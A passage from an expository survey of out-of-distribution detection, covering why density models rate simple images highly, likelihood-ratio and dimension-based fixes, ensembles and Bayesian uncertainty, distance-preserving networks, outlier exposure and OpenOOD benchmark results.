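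Whether a point is typical also depends on the measurement. Li and colleagues compare two measurements on the high-dimensional Gaussian, a point's length and the average of its coordinates. The origin is highly atypical in length but perfectly typical in its average, which is close to zero for nearly every sample. The point whose 1,000 coordinates all equal 1 has a typical length of about 31.6, but its average is far too high.

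### Why simple images score high

Images of house numbers have large areas of nearly uniform color, and a completely uniform image is the extreme case. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 0.589 bits per dimension for constant images, far less than for house numbers. In 2019, Serrà and colleagues based a correction on this link between simplicity and high density.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, derive the effect from a standard identity. If $Q$ is the distribution of the test images and $p_\theta$ the density of the model $P_\theta$, then

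$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P_\theta) - H(Q)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ lowers the average log-likelihood of test images whose distribution differs from the model's. The entropy $H(Q)$ lowers it for test images that vary more, whether or not they are familiar. Unfamiliar images with little variety can therefore have a higher average log-likelihood than familiar ones, despite their larger divergence.

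Suppose each pixel of a training image follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Unfamiliar images have the same mean but a variance of only 1. Their divergence from the training distribution lowers their average log-likelihood by 0.318 nats per pixel, but their lower entropy raises it by 0.693, so they average 0.375 nats per pixel more than familiar images. For images with 1,000 independent pixels, the difference is 375 nats. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also give a bound on how often an individual unfamiliar image will be rated more likely than a familiar one. In this example, it implies that this would happen for at least 99.6% of randomly chosen pairs.

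This accounts for the one-way reversal, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure how much of it comes from entropy, which is hard to estimate for images. Their argument also assumes that the two distributions overlap. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could be a house number, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a density of zero. They acknowledge that real models don't do this, so a poor fit may be part of the problem.

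### What flows learn about pixels

Two studies from 2020, by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues, trace the poor fit to what flows learn. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) summarizes them as showing that the usual convolutional design makes flows concentrate on fine local detail and on correlations between pixels. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors in photographs of frogs, trucks and house numbers. A model that has mostly learned this regularity will give a high density to any image that has it, whatever the image shows.

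There is some evidence that the model's design affects the result. PixelCNN and the VAE separated faces from CIFAR-10 photographs better than Glow did. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, changed the simple distribution $p_z$ instead. They reasoned that a flow can't map one Gaussian onto separate clusters of images without leaving some density between them. They trained Glow on images of trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST, using either one Gaussian or one for each kind of clothing. The average negative log density of handwritten digits rose from 1,372 with one Gaussian to 2,680 with two, so the digits became much less likely.

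The separation between clusters can't be the whole cause. A one-Gaussian flow trained only on trousers still gave digits much higher densities (1,792) than the two-Gaussian version did. The method is also hard to scale because a full dataset would need many clusters, so Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets.

### A change of coordinates changes the ranking

Le Lan and Dinh pointed out in 2020 that densities depend on how one writes down the data. Suppose a brightness value $x$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that $x = 0.1$ and $x = 0.9$ have the same density. If a file stores $y = x^2$ instead, the density becomes

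$$p(y) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{y}}$$

The darker value now has a density of 5 and the brighter one 0.56. A density threshold between the two could flag the brighter value and accept the darker one, even though neither has become more or less unusual.

This shows that even a perfect density does not define which inputs are unusual. It explains the experiments less well, because the models in them all used ordinary pixel values and still erred in a consistent direction.

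### Thin regions

Kamkari and colleagues use local intrinsic dimension to explain how a model can fit its training data well and assign high density to images of house numbers, yet never generate one. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it can change while staying in the region where the model concentrates its density. Simpler images have fewer such directions.

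Their illustration uses two distant Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. Suppose the familiar cloud holds 99.9% of the probability and has a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, like a sheet. The unfamiliar cloud holds the other 0.1% and has a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two, like a thread. The density is ten times higher at the center of the thread than at the center of the sheet, because the thread's small share of the probability is packed into a far smaller volume. A thinner thread could be just as dense with an even smaller share.

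Training does little to prevent a model from assigning high density to unfamiliar images that occupy a region with fewer dimensions than the familiar ones. Moving 0.1% of the probability from the familiar region to the unfamiliar one lowers the average log density of the training data by only about 0.001 nats. The difference in dimensions also explains the direction of the reversal. If the unfamiliar images filled a region with more dimensions than the familiar ones, a high density there would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate such images.

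Kamkari and colleagues tested the thin-region explanation by estimating the local dimension of each image. In a flow trained on clothing, handwritten digits had higher densities than clothing but lower local dimensions, as predicted. The flow also gave its own generated samples lower densities than the digits. Because those samples come from the model's own distribution, poor fit to the training images cannot fully explain the reversal. The thin-region explanation does not explain why images of house numbers fall in a thin region, and for that Kamkari and colleagues rely on the work on local pixel structure.

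### What the density leaves out

Even without any of these effects, $p(x)$ would not be enough, because it supplies only one of the two densities in the Bayes' rule ratio given earlier. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The log ratio is

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} = -\frac{(x-2)^2}{2} + \frac{x^2}{2} = 2x - 2$$

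At $x = -3$, the log ratio is −8, so the familiar distribution is about 3,000 times as likely as the unfamiliar one to produce this value, which is rare but clearly familiar. At $x = 2$, the familiar density is 12 times as high as at −3, yet the unfamiliar distribution is about seven times as likely as the familiar one to produce the value. A detector that flags low densities would reject −3 before 2.

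A better density model can therefore be a worse detector. Ranking inputs by the exact familiar density separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.855, while ranking by the ratio gives 0.921, the best possible. If the model wrongly places the mean of the familiar data at −1, its fit gets worse, but its AUROC rises to 0.919. As the mean moves further away, the AUROC approaches 0.921 while the fit gets worse without limit.

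This example uses unfamiliar data chosen to make the point, but Li and colleagues found the same conflict in trained models. It appeared in their Gaussian fits to classifier features, described earlier, and in flows of various sizes trained on celebrity faces. The worst-fitting flows detected CIFAR-10 photographs poorly. Detection improved as the fit improved, then declined among the best-fitting flows.

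A detailed density model can also rate inputs by differences that may not matter. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, and breeds are equally common within each species, a given dog breed is 100 times rarer than a given cat breed. A model that captured this would rate every dog as much more unusual than any cat. Ignoring breeds would work better for detecting other animals, but someone has to decide in advance to ignore them.

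### Comparing one density with another

Likelihood-ratio detectors compare the trained model's density with that of a reference model, $r(x)$:

$$S(x) = \log p(x) - \log r(x)$$

A low score indicates an unfamiliar input. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy of the test images affects both terms of the score equally, so it cancels on average. The effect of a change of coordinates cancels too. The difficulty is choosing the reference model. In 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed training it on randomly altered training images, so that it captures the background more than the content. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained theirs on 80 million unrelated small images, which requires outside data.

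Serrà and colleagues used an image compressor such as PNG as the reference. The score is $\log_2 p(x) + L(x)$, where $L(x)$ is the size of the compressed file in bits. The CIFAR-10 flow assigns an average house number a $\log_2 p(x)$ of about −7,300 and an average familiar photograph about −10,600. If their compressed files took 9,000 and 15,000 bits, the scores would be 1,700 and 4,400, and the photograph would correctly rank as more familiar.

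Kamkari and colleagues compared these methods with their own, which accepts an image only if its density and its estimated local dimension each exceed a threshold. In a flow, the estimate counts the directions in which a small change in $z$ noticeably changes the image. The table shows AUROC. All methods in the flow rows used the same trained flow, and all methods in the diffusion rows used the same diffusion model.

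| Score | Clothing vs. digits | CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs. faces | House numbers vs. CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: density alone | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Flow: likelihood ratio | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Flow: complexity correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Flow: density and dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion: density alone | 0.240 | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
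| Diffusion: reconstruction | 0.970 | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.984 |
| Diffusion: density and dimension | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |

In the last column, where house numbers are the familiar images, plain density works almost perfectly, and both the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction make detection worse. A correction that lowers the scores of simple images also raises those of complex ones, so it makes unfamiliar images look more familiar when they are the complex ones. Adding the dimension threshold does no harm in this case.

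The two-threshold results are probably somewhat optimistic. Kamkari and colleagues computed AUROC using the best pair of thresholds at each false positive rate, which can only be found with labeled OOD images. A deployed detector would have to set both thresholds without them. Even with this advantage, the method's AUROC was only about 0.65 at telling CIFAR-10 from faces. A specialized model, the normalized autoencoder, did much better on faces (0.887) but worse than plain density on the easy case (0.948), and its design gives up image quality to improve detection.

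In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) formally require that a new score never do worse than the density it replaces, including on the easy cases. They find that the main existing methods don't guarantee this. Their own method, for VAEs and diffusion models, combines a compression-based correction with a better-fitting distribution for the model's internal variables, and they report that it meets the requirement on a wide range of tasks. However, their formal measure compares methods by the gap between average ID and OOD scores, which is a weak standard because doubling every score doubles the gap without changing which images the detector catches.

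### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. They produce much better pictures than earlier density models, but the table shows that their densities have the same problem with house numbers. A common alternative to using the density is to add noise to a test image, let the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. Researchers hope that the model can restore only the kinds of image it has learned.

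The reconstruction row in the table shows that this can work well, although that version compares images using a separate pre-trained network. Li and colleagues found a serious exception when they used the noise-removal error of the Diffusion Transformer, a large model trained on ImageNet, as the detection score. The score worked reasonably well on the nature photographs of iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model often restored the texture pictures accurately, though it had never trained on them. The local patterns it had learned evidently carried over to unfamiliar images, much as in the flows.

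Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the problem is partly caused by reducing an image to one number. They prove that whenever different inputs share the same score, there are different distributions that no test of that score can tell apart. For example, the standard one-dimensional Gaussian has the same density at $x$ and $-x$, so a source that produced only its positive values would yield the same distribution of density scores as the full Gaussian.

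Their detector, DISC, compares an image with its restored version at many noise levels, using several measures such as structural and perceptual similarity. They report that DISC matches or beats leading detectors on images and tables of data, and that it can also identify the type of shift, such as a corrupted image or a new kind of object. Using several measures can separate inputs that a single measure would confuse, but the proof's reasoning still applies to inputs that have the same values on every measure.

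## Training networks to be less certain on unfamiliar inputs

Most of the detectors described so far use a trained network without changing it. Other methods change the training so that the output becomes less certain on unfamiliar inputs. Some train several networks and look for disagreement among their predictions, some build networks whose features preserve the distances between inputs, and some add unfamiliar examples to the training data. Each approach relies on a different assumption about future inputs.

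### Disagreement between models

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data about equally well. These settings give similar predictions on familiar inputs but can give different ones on unfamiliar inputs. Uncertainty about which setting is right is epistemic uncertainty, and more training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the inputs themselves, as when a photograph is too dark to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

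*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using ensembles of separately trained networks to estimate uncertainty, and reported that they were less certain on examples from unknown distributions. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights. The distribution before training is the prior, and updating it on the training data gives the posterior. Computing the exact posterior of a large network is impractical, so researchers approximate it, often with a Gaussian, and draw random sets of weights from the approximation. Each set serves as an ensemble member.

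The entropy of a prediction $p$ is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. If $p^{(i)}$ is the prediction of member $i$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average over $M$ members, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(i)}\bigr)}_{\text{expected entropy (aleatoric)}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information (epistemic)}}$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much we would learn from the true label about which member is right. It is zero when all members make the same prediction. The table shows three cases with two members and two classes.

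| Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both of the first two rows, so its softmax confidence is the same. Mutual information is higher in the first row, where the members' predictions conflict, than in the second, where both members give the two classes equal probability. This difference helps distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones, which is difficult with scores from a single network. Mutual information fails in the third row, where both members classify an airplane as "dog" with 90% confidence, because it is zero when their predictions are identical.

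An ensemble can detect unfamiliar inputs only if its models, which agree on the training data, disagree on those inputs. The method does not guarantee that they will. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares an input with the training inputs, so users have to test whether its models disagree on unfamiliar ones.

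In some networks, ensemble members barely disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks for data made of nodes and links, such as readings from connected road sensors. Separately trained members learned very similar functions. Under covariate shift, their errors grew but they kept agreeing, and the ensemble improved log-likelihood by less than 3%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied models that label every pixel of an image, and also found little epistemic uncertainty in nearly all of them. Ensembles were still the best of these models at OOD detection, which fits their good calibration on distorted photographs.

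### Why more training data can make detection worse

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data, the posterior would settle on a single setting of the weights. The model would then have no epistemic uncertainty with which to flag unfamiliar inputs, though such inputs would still exist. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty, like the logit scores, does not measure whether an input is out of distribution.

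One experiment used the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with a new final layer fitted to three classes (airplane, dog and truck). A Laplace approximation estimated the posterior over that layer's weights by centering a Gaussian on the best-fitting weights and making it narrower where the data constrain them more tightly. With more training examples, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary layer with fixed weights.

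A small linear model shows when this happens. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of two features, and the prior variance of each weight and the variance of the noise are all 1. In the $N$ training examples, the first feature is always 1 and the second is always 0. For a new input with features $(h_1, h_2)$, the variance of the output is

$$\frac{h_1^2}{N+1} + h_2^2$$

With 999 examples, an input with features (1, 0) has a variance of 0.001, while one with features (0, 1) still has a variance of 1. More data reduce the uncertainty only in directions that the training features cover. A dog whose features match a cat's lies in one of those directions, so the model soon becomes certain about it. In practice, training features also vary at least slightly in most directions, so the uncertainty eventually falls almost everywhere.

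The argument is about the limit of unlimited data, but with small training sets, more data can have the opposite effect. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained small networks on 500 to 5,000 handwritten digits. They tested detection on images of clothing, Japanese characters, characters from other alphabets and letters in unusual fonts. The table shows AUROC averaged over these four collections. The first two scores use the same entropy measure, computed from an ordinary network's prediction and from a Bayesian network's average prediction.

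| Training digits | Entropy, ordinary network | Entropy, Bayesian network | Mutual information, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |

Mutual information became a better detector as the training set grew. This result differs from Li and colleagues', probably because they held the features fixed, while these networks learned theirs from the digits. Better features can outweigh the effect of a narrower posterior, at least up to 5,000 training examples.

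The Bayesian networks also classified more accurately when trained on 500 digits, at 92.6% against 84.2%. This could explain part of their advantage but not all of it, because with 5,000 digits the accuracies were 97.9% and 97.0% and the gap in AUROC was still 16 points. But the ordinary networks may have been a weak baseline, since their AUROC on characters from other alphabets rose from 0.145 to 0.858 and then fell to 0.717 as the training set grew.

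On CIFAR-10, again with 5,000 training images, the advantage nearly disappeared. Both kinds of network started from weights learned on ImageNet, and average AUROC was 0.905 for the ordinary network's entropy and 0.912 for the Bayesian network's. Mutual information reached only 0.687. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simpler prior they used for these networks, though the architecture and pre-training also changed. The largest of the Bayesian network's averaged logits did best, at 0.926.

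Both methods need a lot of computation. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and five times as much storage. Raina and Schmah drew 500 sets of weights for every prediction, which raised the time per prediction from 0.002–0.03 seconds to 0.03–0.12 seconds.

### Networks that preserve distance

A single network could do the same job if its features stayed far apart whenever its inputs were far apart, since that would rule out feature collapse. Image networks often consist of residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input, so that $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Spectral normalization limits the correction. It rescales each weight matrix in $g$ whenever the matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can lengthen any vector, exceeds a chosen bound. ReLU never increases distances, so these bounds together keep $g$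 from stretching any distance by more than some factor $c$. If $c$ is below 1, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$

$$(1-c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\leq\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\leq\; (1+c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower limit prevents different inputs from receiving the same features, while the upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features far. Spectral normalization alone would give only an upper limit, which a layer that returned zero for every input would also satisfy, so the lower limit comes from adding $x$ back in.

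The output layer then has to turn an input's distance from the training data into uncertainty. With an ordinary final layer, a ReLU network instead becomes more confident far from its data. Three well-known designs replace or supplement that layer.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) uses an approximate Gaussian process, which treats the output as an unknown function whose values at nearby points are probably similar. Each training example reduces the uncertainty around it. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the correlation between two points at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2}$. One exact observation then leaves a variance of

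$$\sigma^2 = 1 - e^{-d^2}$$

The variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2, almost as high as it would be with no training data. SNGP shrinks the logits as the variance grows, which evens out the probabilities.

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) uses a radial-basis output. It keeps a center $e_k$ in feature space for each class and, in simplified form, scores an input by

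$$s_k(x) = e^{-\lVert h(x) - e_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is now a fixed width. With $\sigma = 1$, the score is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The scores of the classes need not add up to 1, so an input can score close to zero on "cat" and on "dog". DUQ preserves distances with a penalty on the network's gradients instead of spectral normalization.

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the ordinary softmax output. It trains the network with spectral normalization, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and uses the combined density as the detection score, similar to the Mahalanobis score.

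These designs need only one network and one pass for each prediction, but their guarantee weakens with depth because the limits multiply from block to block. With $c = 0.5$ and ten blocks, the distance between two inputs could shrink to about a thousandth of its original value or grow to about 58 times that value. The lower limit also requires each block to return as many numbers as it receives. Most image networks reduce hundreds of thousands of pixel values to a few thousand features or fewer, and no continuous function can do that without giving some different inputs the same features.

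Another drawback is that classification benefits from discarding some distances. A good classifier should give almost the same features to a dog and the same dog moved a few pixels to the left, although the two images may differ in most of their pixels. A network that preserves distance has to keep some of that difference, so a tight bound can reduce accuracy. Preserving more information also doesn't show which information matters for detection, so irrelevant feature directions remain a problem. These methods assume that future unfamiliar inputs will be far from the training data, as measured by the distance the network preserves.

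### An extra class that takes over far from the data

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* proposes the extra class mentioned earlier, which provably dominates far from the data. The method, PreLoad, doesn't need to preserve distances. It gives the extra class, $K+1$, the logit

$$z_{K+1} = \sum_j w_{K+1,j}\, h_j^2 + b_{K+1}, \qquad w_{K+1,j} > 0$$

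The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, while the extra class's logit grows with their squares. For example, with a single feature $h$, a known class might have the logit $2h$ and the extra class $0.1h^2 - 5$. At $h = 10$, the known class leads by 20 to 5. At $h = 30$, the extra class leads by 85 to 60, and its lead keeps growing as $h$ increases. For ReLU networks, the proof covers almost every direction in input space.

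The experimental results are consistent with this. When the researchers multiplied images of random noise by 10,000, ordinary networks trained on five different collections had an FPR95 of at least 99.4%, while PreLoad's was zero for every collection. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the features also scored zero, but it did far worse on realistic images. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the mixture lowered average FPR95 from 51.1% to 38.0%, but with handwritten digits, average FPR95 rose from 10.9% to 47.7%. The researchers called this baseline DDU but fitted the mixture to the features of an ordinarily trained network, so the results don't test the effect of preserving distance.

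PreLoad's guarantee covers inputs whose features grow without limit. An unfamiliar photograph usually has weaker features than a familiar one, so squaring them gives the extra class no automatic advantage. PreLoad has to learn to detect such photographs from examples of unfamiliar images.

### Training on chosen outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed giving the classifier such examples directly. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

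$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. With two classes, an outlier that the network classifies as "dog" with 95% confidence adds 1.52 to the average in the second term, while an even split adds 0.69, the minimum. A detector can then use plain softmax confidence.

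Minimizing this loss separately for every possible input shows what the method can and can't teach. Let $p(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs, $q(x)$ the density of the outliers and $p(k \mid x)$ the true probability of class $k$. The best possible output is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,p(k\mid x) + \alpha\, q(x)/K}{p(x) + \alpha\, q(x)}$$

For a clear picture of a dog, with two classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the confidence that minimizes the loss is 1 if such pictures never occur among the outliers, 0.83 if they are equally common in both sets, and 0.58 if they are ten times as common among the outliers. Where both densities are zero, the loss doesn't constrain the output. The method assumes that future unfamiliar inputs will resemble the chosen outliers, or at least that uncertainty learned on the outliers will carry over to those inputs.

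Hendrycks and colleagues reported that outlier exposure significantly improved detection on text and on small and large images. They also used it to make density models less likely to assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. They later released a set of 300,000 outlier images, which the PreLoad experiments used. They had removed images belonging to classes in the CIFAR collections and in two collections of scenes, since these collections often serve as test data. The table shows average FPR95 over six test collections, two of which consist of noise. The "none" class is an ordinary additional class that the network learns to assign to the outliers.

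| Training images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | "None" class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.9% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Clothing | 70.6% | 31.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| House numbers | 23.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

These improvements are much larger than those from most post-hoc scores, but they shrink when the familiar data are more varied. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a network trained with 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers still had an FPR95 of 69.2%. The paper's method lowered this to 63.6%, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.858 to 0.808.

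### Noise and synthetic outliers

Collecting realistic outliers takes effort and risks including the very classes used for testing. Hein and colleagues used noise instead. Half of their outliers were training images with the pixels shuffled and half were random pixels, and they smoothed all of them. Their first method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), lowers the highest class probability on these images. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) also searches around each noise image $z$ for the version on which the network is most confident, and lowers the confidence there:

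$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACET}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{noise}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \leq 0.3}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\Bigr]$$

The search may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. CEDA is the same method without the search. The table shows AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
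|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

Both methods greatly improved the detection of house numbers, although neither used them in training, but didn't improve the detection of CIFAR-100 images or classrooms. Blurry noise and house numbers both have smooth areas and little detail, which may be why training on the noise helped with house numbers but not with photographs of new objects. CEDA also failed on altered noise, so low confidence on a set of outliers doesn't ensure low confidence on inputs close to them. The ReLU theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, ACET raised the median multiplier at which confidence on noise reached 99.9% from 8.1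 to 45.3. For those trained on CIFAR-100, the multiplier stayed at 9.9.

Other methods create outliers in feature space. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) as estimating the distribution of each class's features and drawing outliers from its low-probability regions. *BootOOD* (2025) also builds outliers from the features of familiar images and needs no outside data. It argues that even carefully chosen outside outliers may miss the fine distinctions that near-OOD detection requires.

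Synthetic features also fail to cover some unfamiliar inputs. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs fell among those of cats, where the density is high. A method that draws outliers from low-density regions would never produce features like these, so training would still reward confidence there. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls finding diverse and representative synthetic outliers a key challenge.

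### The cost in accuracy under covariate shift

Li and colleagues tested how outlier exposure affects ordinary classification. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without exposure to TIN-597, a set of photographs from other classes. Exposure improved detection on most collections of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. It also lowered accuracy on familiar images, and accuracy fell by over 10% on images with covariate shift, including blurred and noisy CIFAR-10 pictures and the same kinds of object from two other collections.

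The formula for the best output suggests why. A dog photographed in another style may be rarer among the familiar images than similar-looking pictures are among the outliers, in which case the network learns to spread its probability over all the classes. The choice of data may have made this worse. The outliers and many of the images in the two other collections come from ImageNet, so the network could have learned to be less certain about pictures that look like ImageNet photographs, though that can't explain the loss on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures.

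In Hein and colleagues' experiments, training on noise left accuracy on familiar images almost unchanged. Because noise doesn't resemble dogs in any style, training on it is less likely to lower the network's confidence on them, but it is also less useful for detecting new animals. Exposure to photographs can also help under covariate shift. In the PreLoad experiments, networks trained with outlier exposure were the best calibrated on heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images. A network's confidence can match its accuracy more closely even if it is right less often. This helps a system that abstains when confidence is low more than one that must always answer.

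### An explicit "other" class

Adding a class for everything else lets the cat-dog classifier output "neither". It also pushes training to strengthen features that separate the outliers from the known classes, which may explain why the "none" class did better than outlier exposure on most of the collections in the table above. Adding 80 labeled classes helped Dietterich and Guyer's detector in a related way.

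Li and colleagues accept that adding an "other" class is the most natural fix, since it gives the network an output for unfamiliar inputs, but they show that it can work for only some of those inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other", and tested it on the remaining classes. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice. The network had evidently learned what separates porcupines from cups, and hamsters and mice are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

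With only two classes of outliers, the experiment shows how the method fails more than how often it would fail with a broad set. The "none" class in the PreLoad experiments, by comparison, had 300,000 varied images to learn from. A broad set isn't always available, though. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of industrial machines, where engineers can record plenty of sound from normal operation but may have only a small set of outliers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on photographs of plant disease, treats an explicit class trained on labeled examples of the expected OOD images as a kind of upper bound, because it assumes that someone already knows what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Li and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for driving, where unfamiliar situations will always occur but each one is different.

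## What benchmark results show and what theory allows

A detector can look strong in one paper and weak in another just because the researchers chose different networks and unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the tests in more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, tests about 40 methods under one protocol.

### How OpenOOD v1.5 works

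OpenOOD v1.5 has four standard tests, whose familiar data are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. In the CIFAR tests, the near-OOD images come from the other CIFAR collection and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs.

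The table lists AUROC first for near-OOD images, then for far-OOD images. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the energy score. Rotation prediction trains the network to recognize how far an image is rotated, and uses that ability to detect OOD images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
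| Maximum logit | 0.875 / 0.911 | 0.811 / 0.797 | 0.765 / 0.896 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.806 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.927 / 0.966 | 0.764 / 0.884 | 0.765 / 0.900 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.883 / 0.814 | – |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is best on ImageNet but does much worse than plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10. This fits a warning by Yang and colleagues that CIFAR results may not carry over to ImageNet. Far-OOD images are usually easier to detect than near-OOD images, but on CIFAR-100 softmax confidence does slightly worse on the far-OOD ones.

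Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is still poor. ASH scores 0.782, only about 0.02 higher than softmax confidence, the oldest method in the table. Zhang and colleagues report their best result, 0.822, for ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which adds altered copies of the training pictures.

### Rankings depend on the network

The ImageNet results in the table all come from ResNet-50 networks. When Zhang and colleagues switched to two vision transformers, accuracy rose from 76% to about 81%, but detection did not noticeably improve. ASH and ReAct did much worse than on ResNet-50, while relative Mahalanobis did much better.

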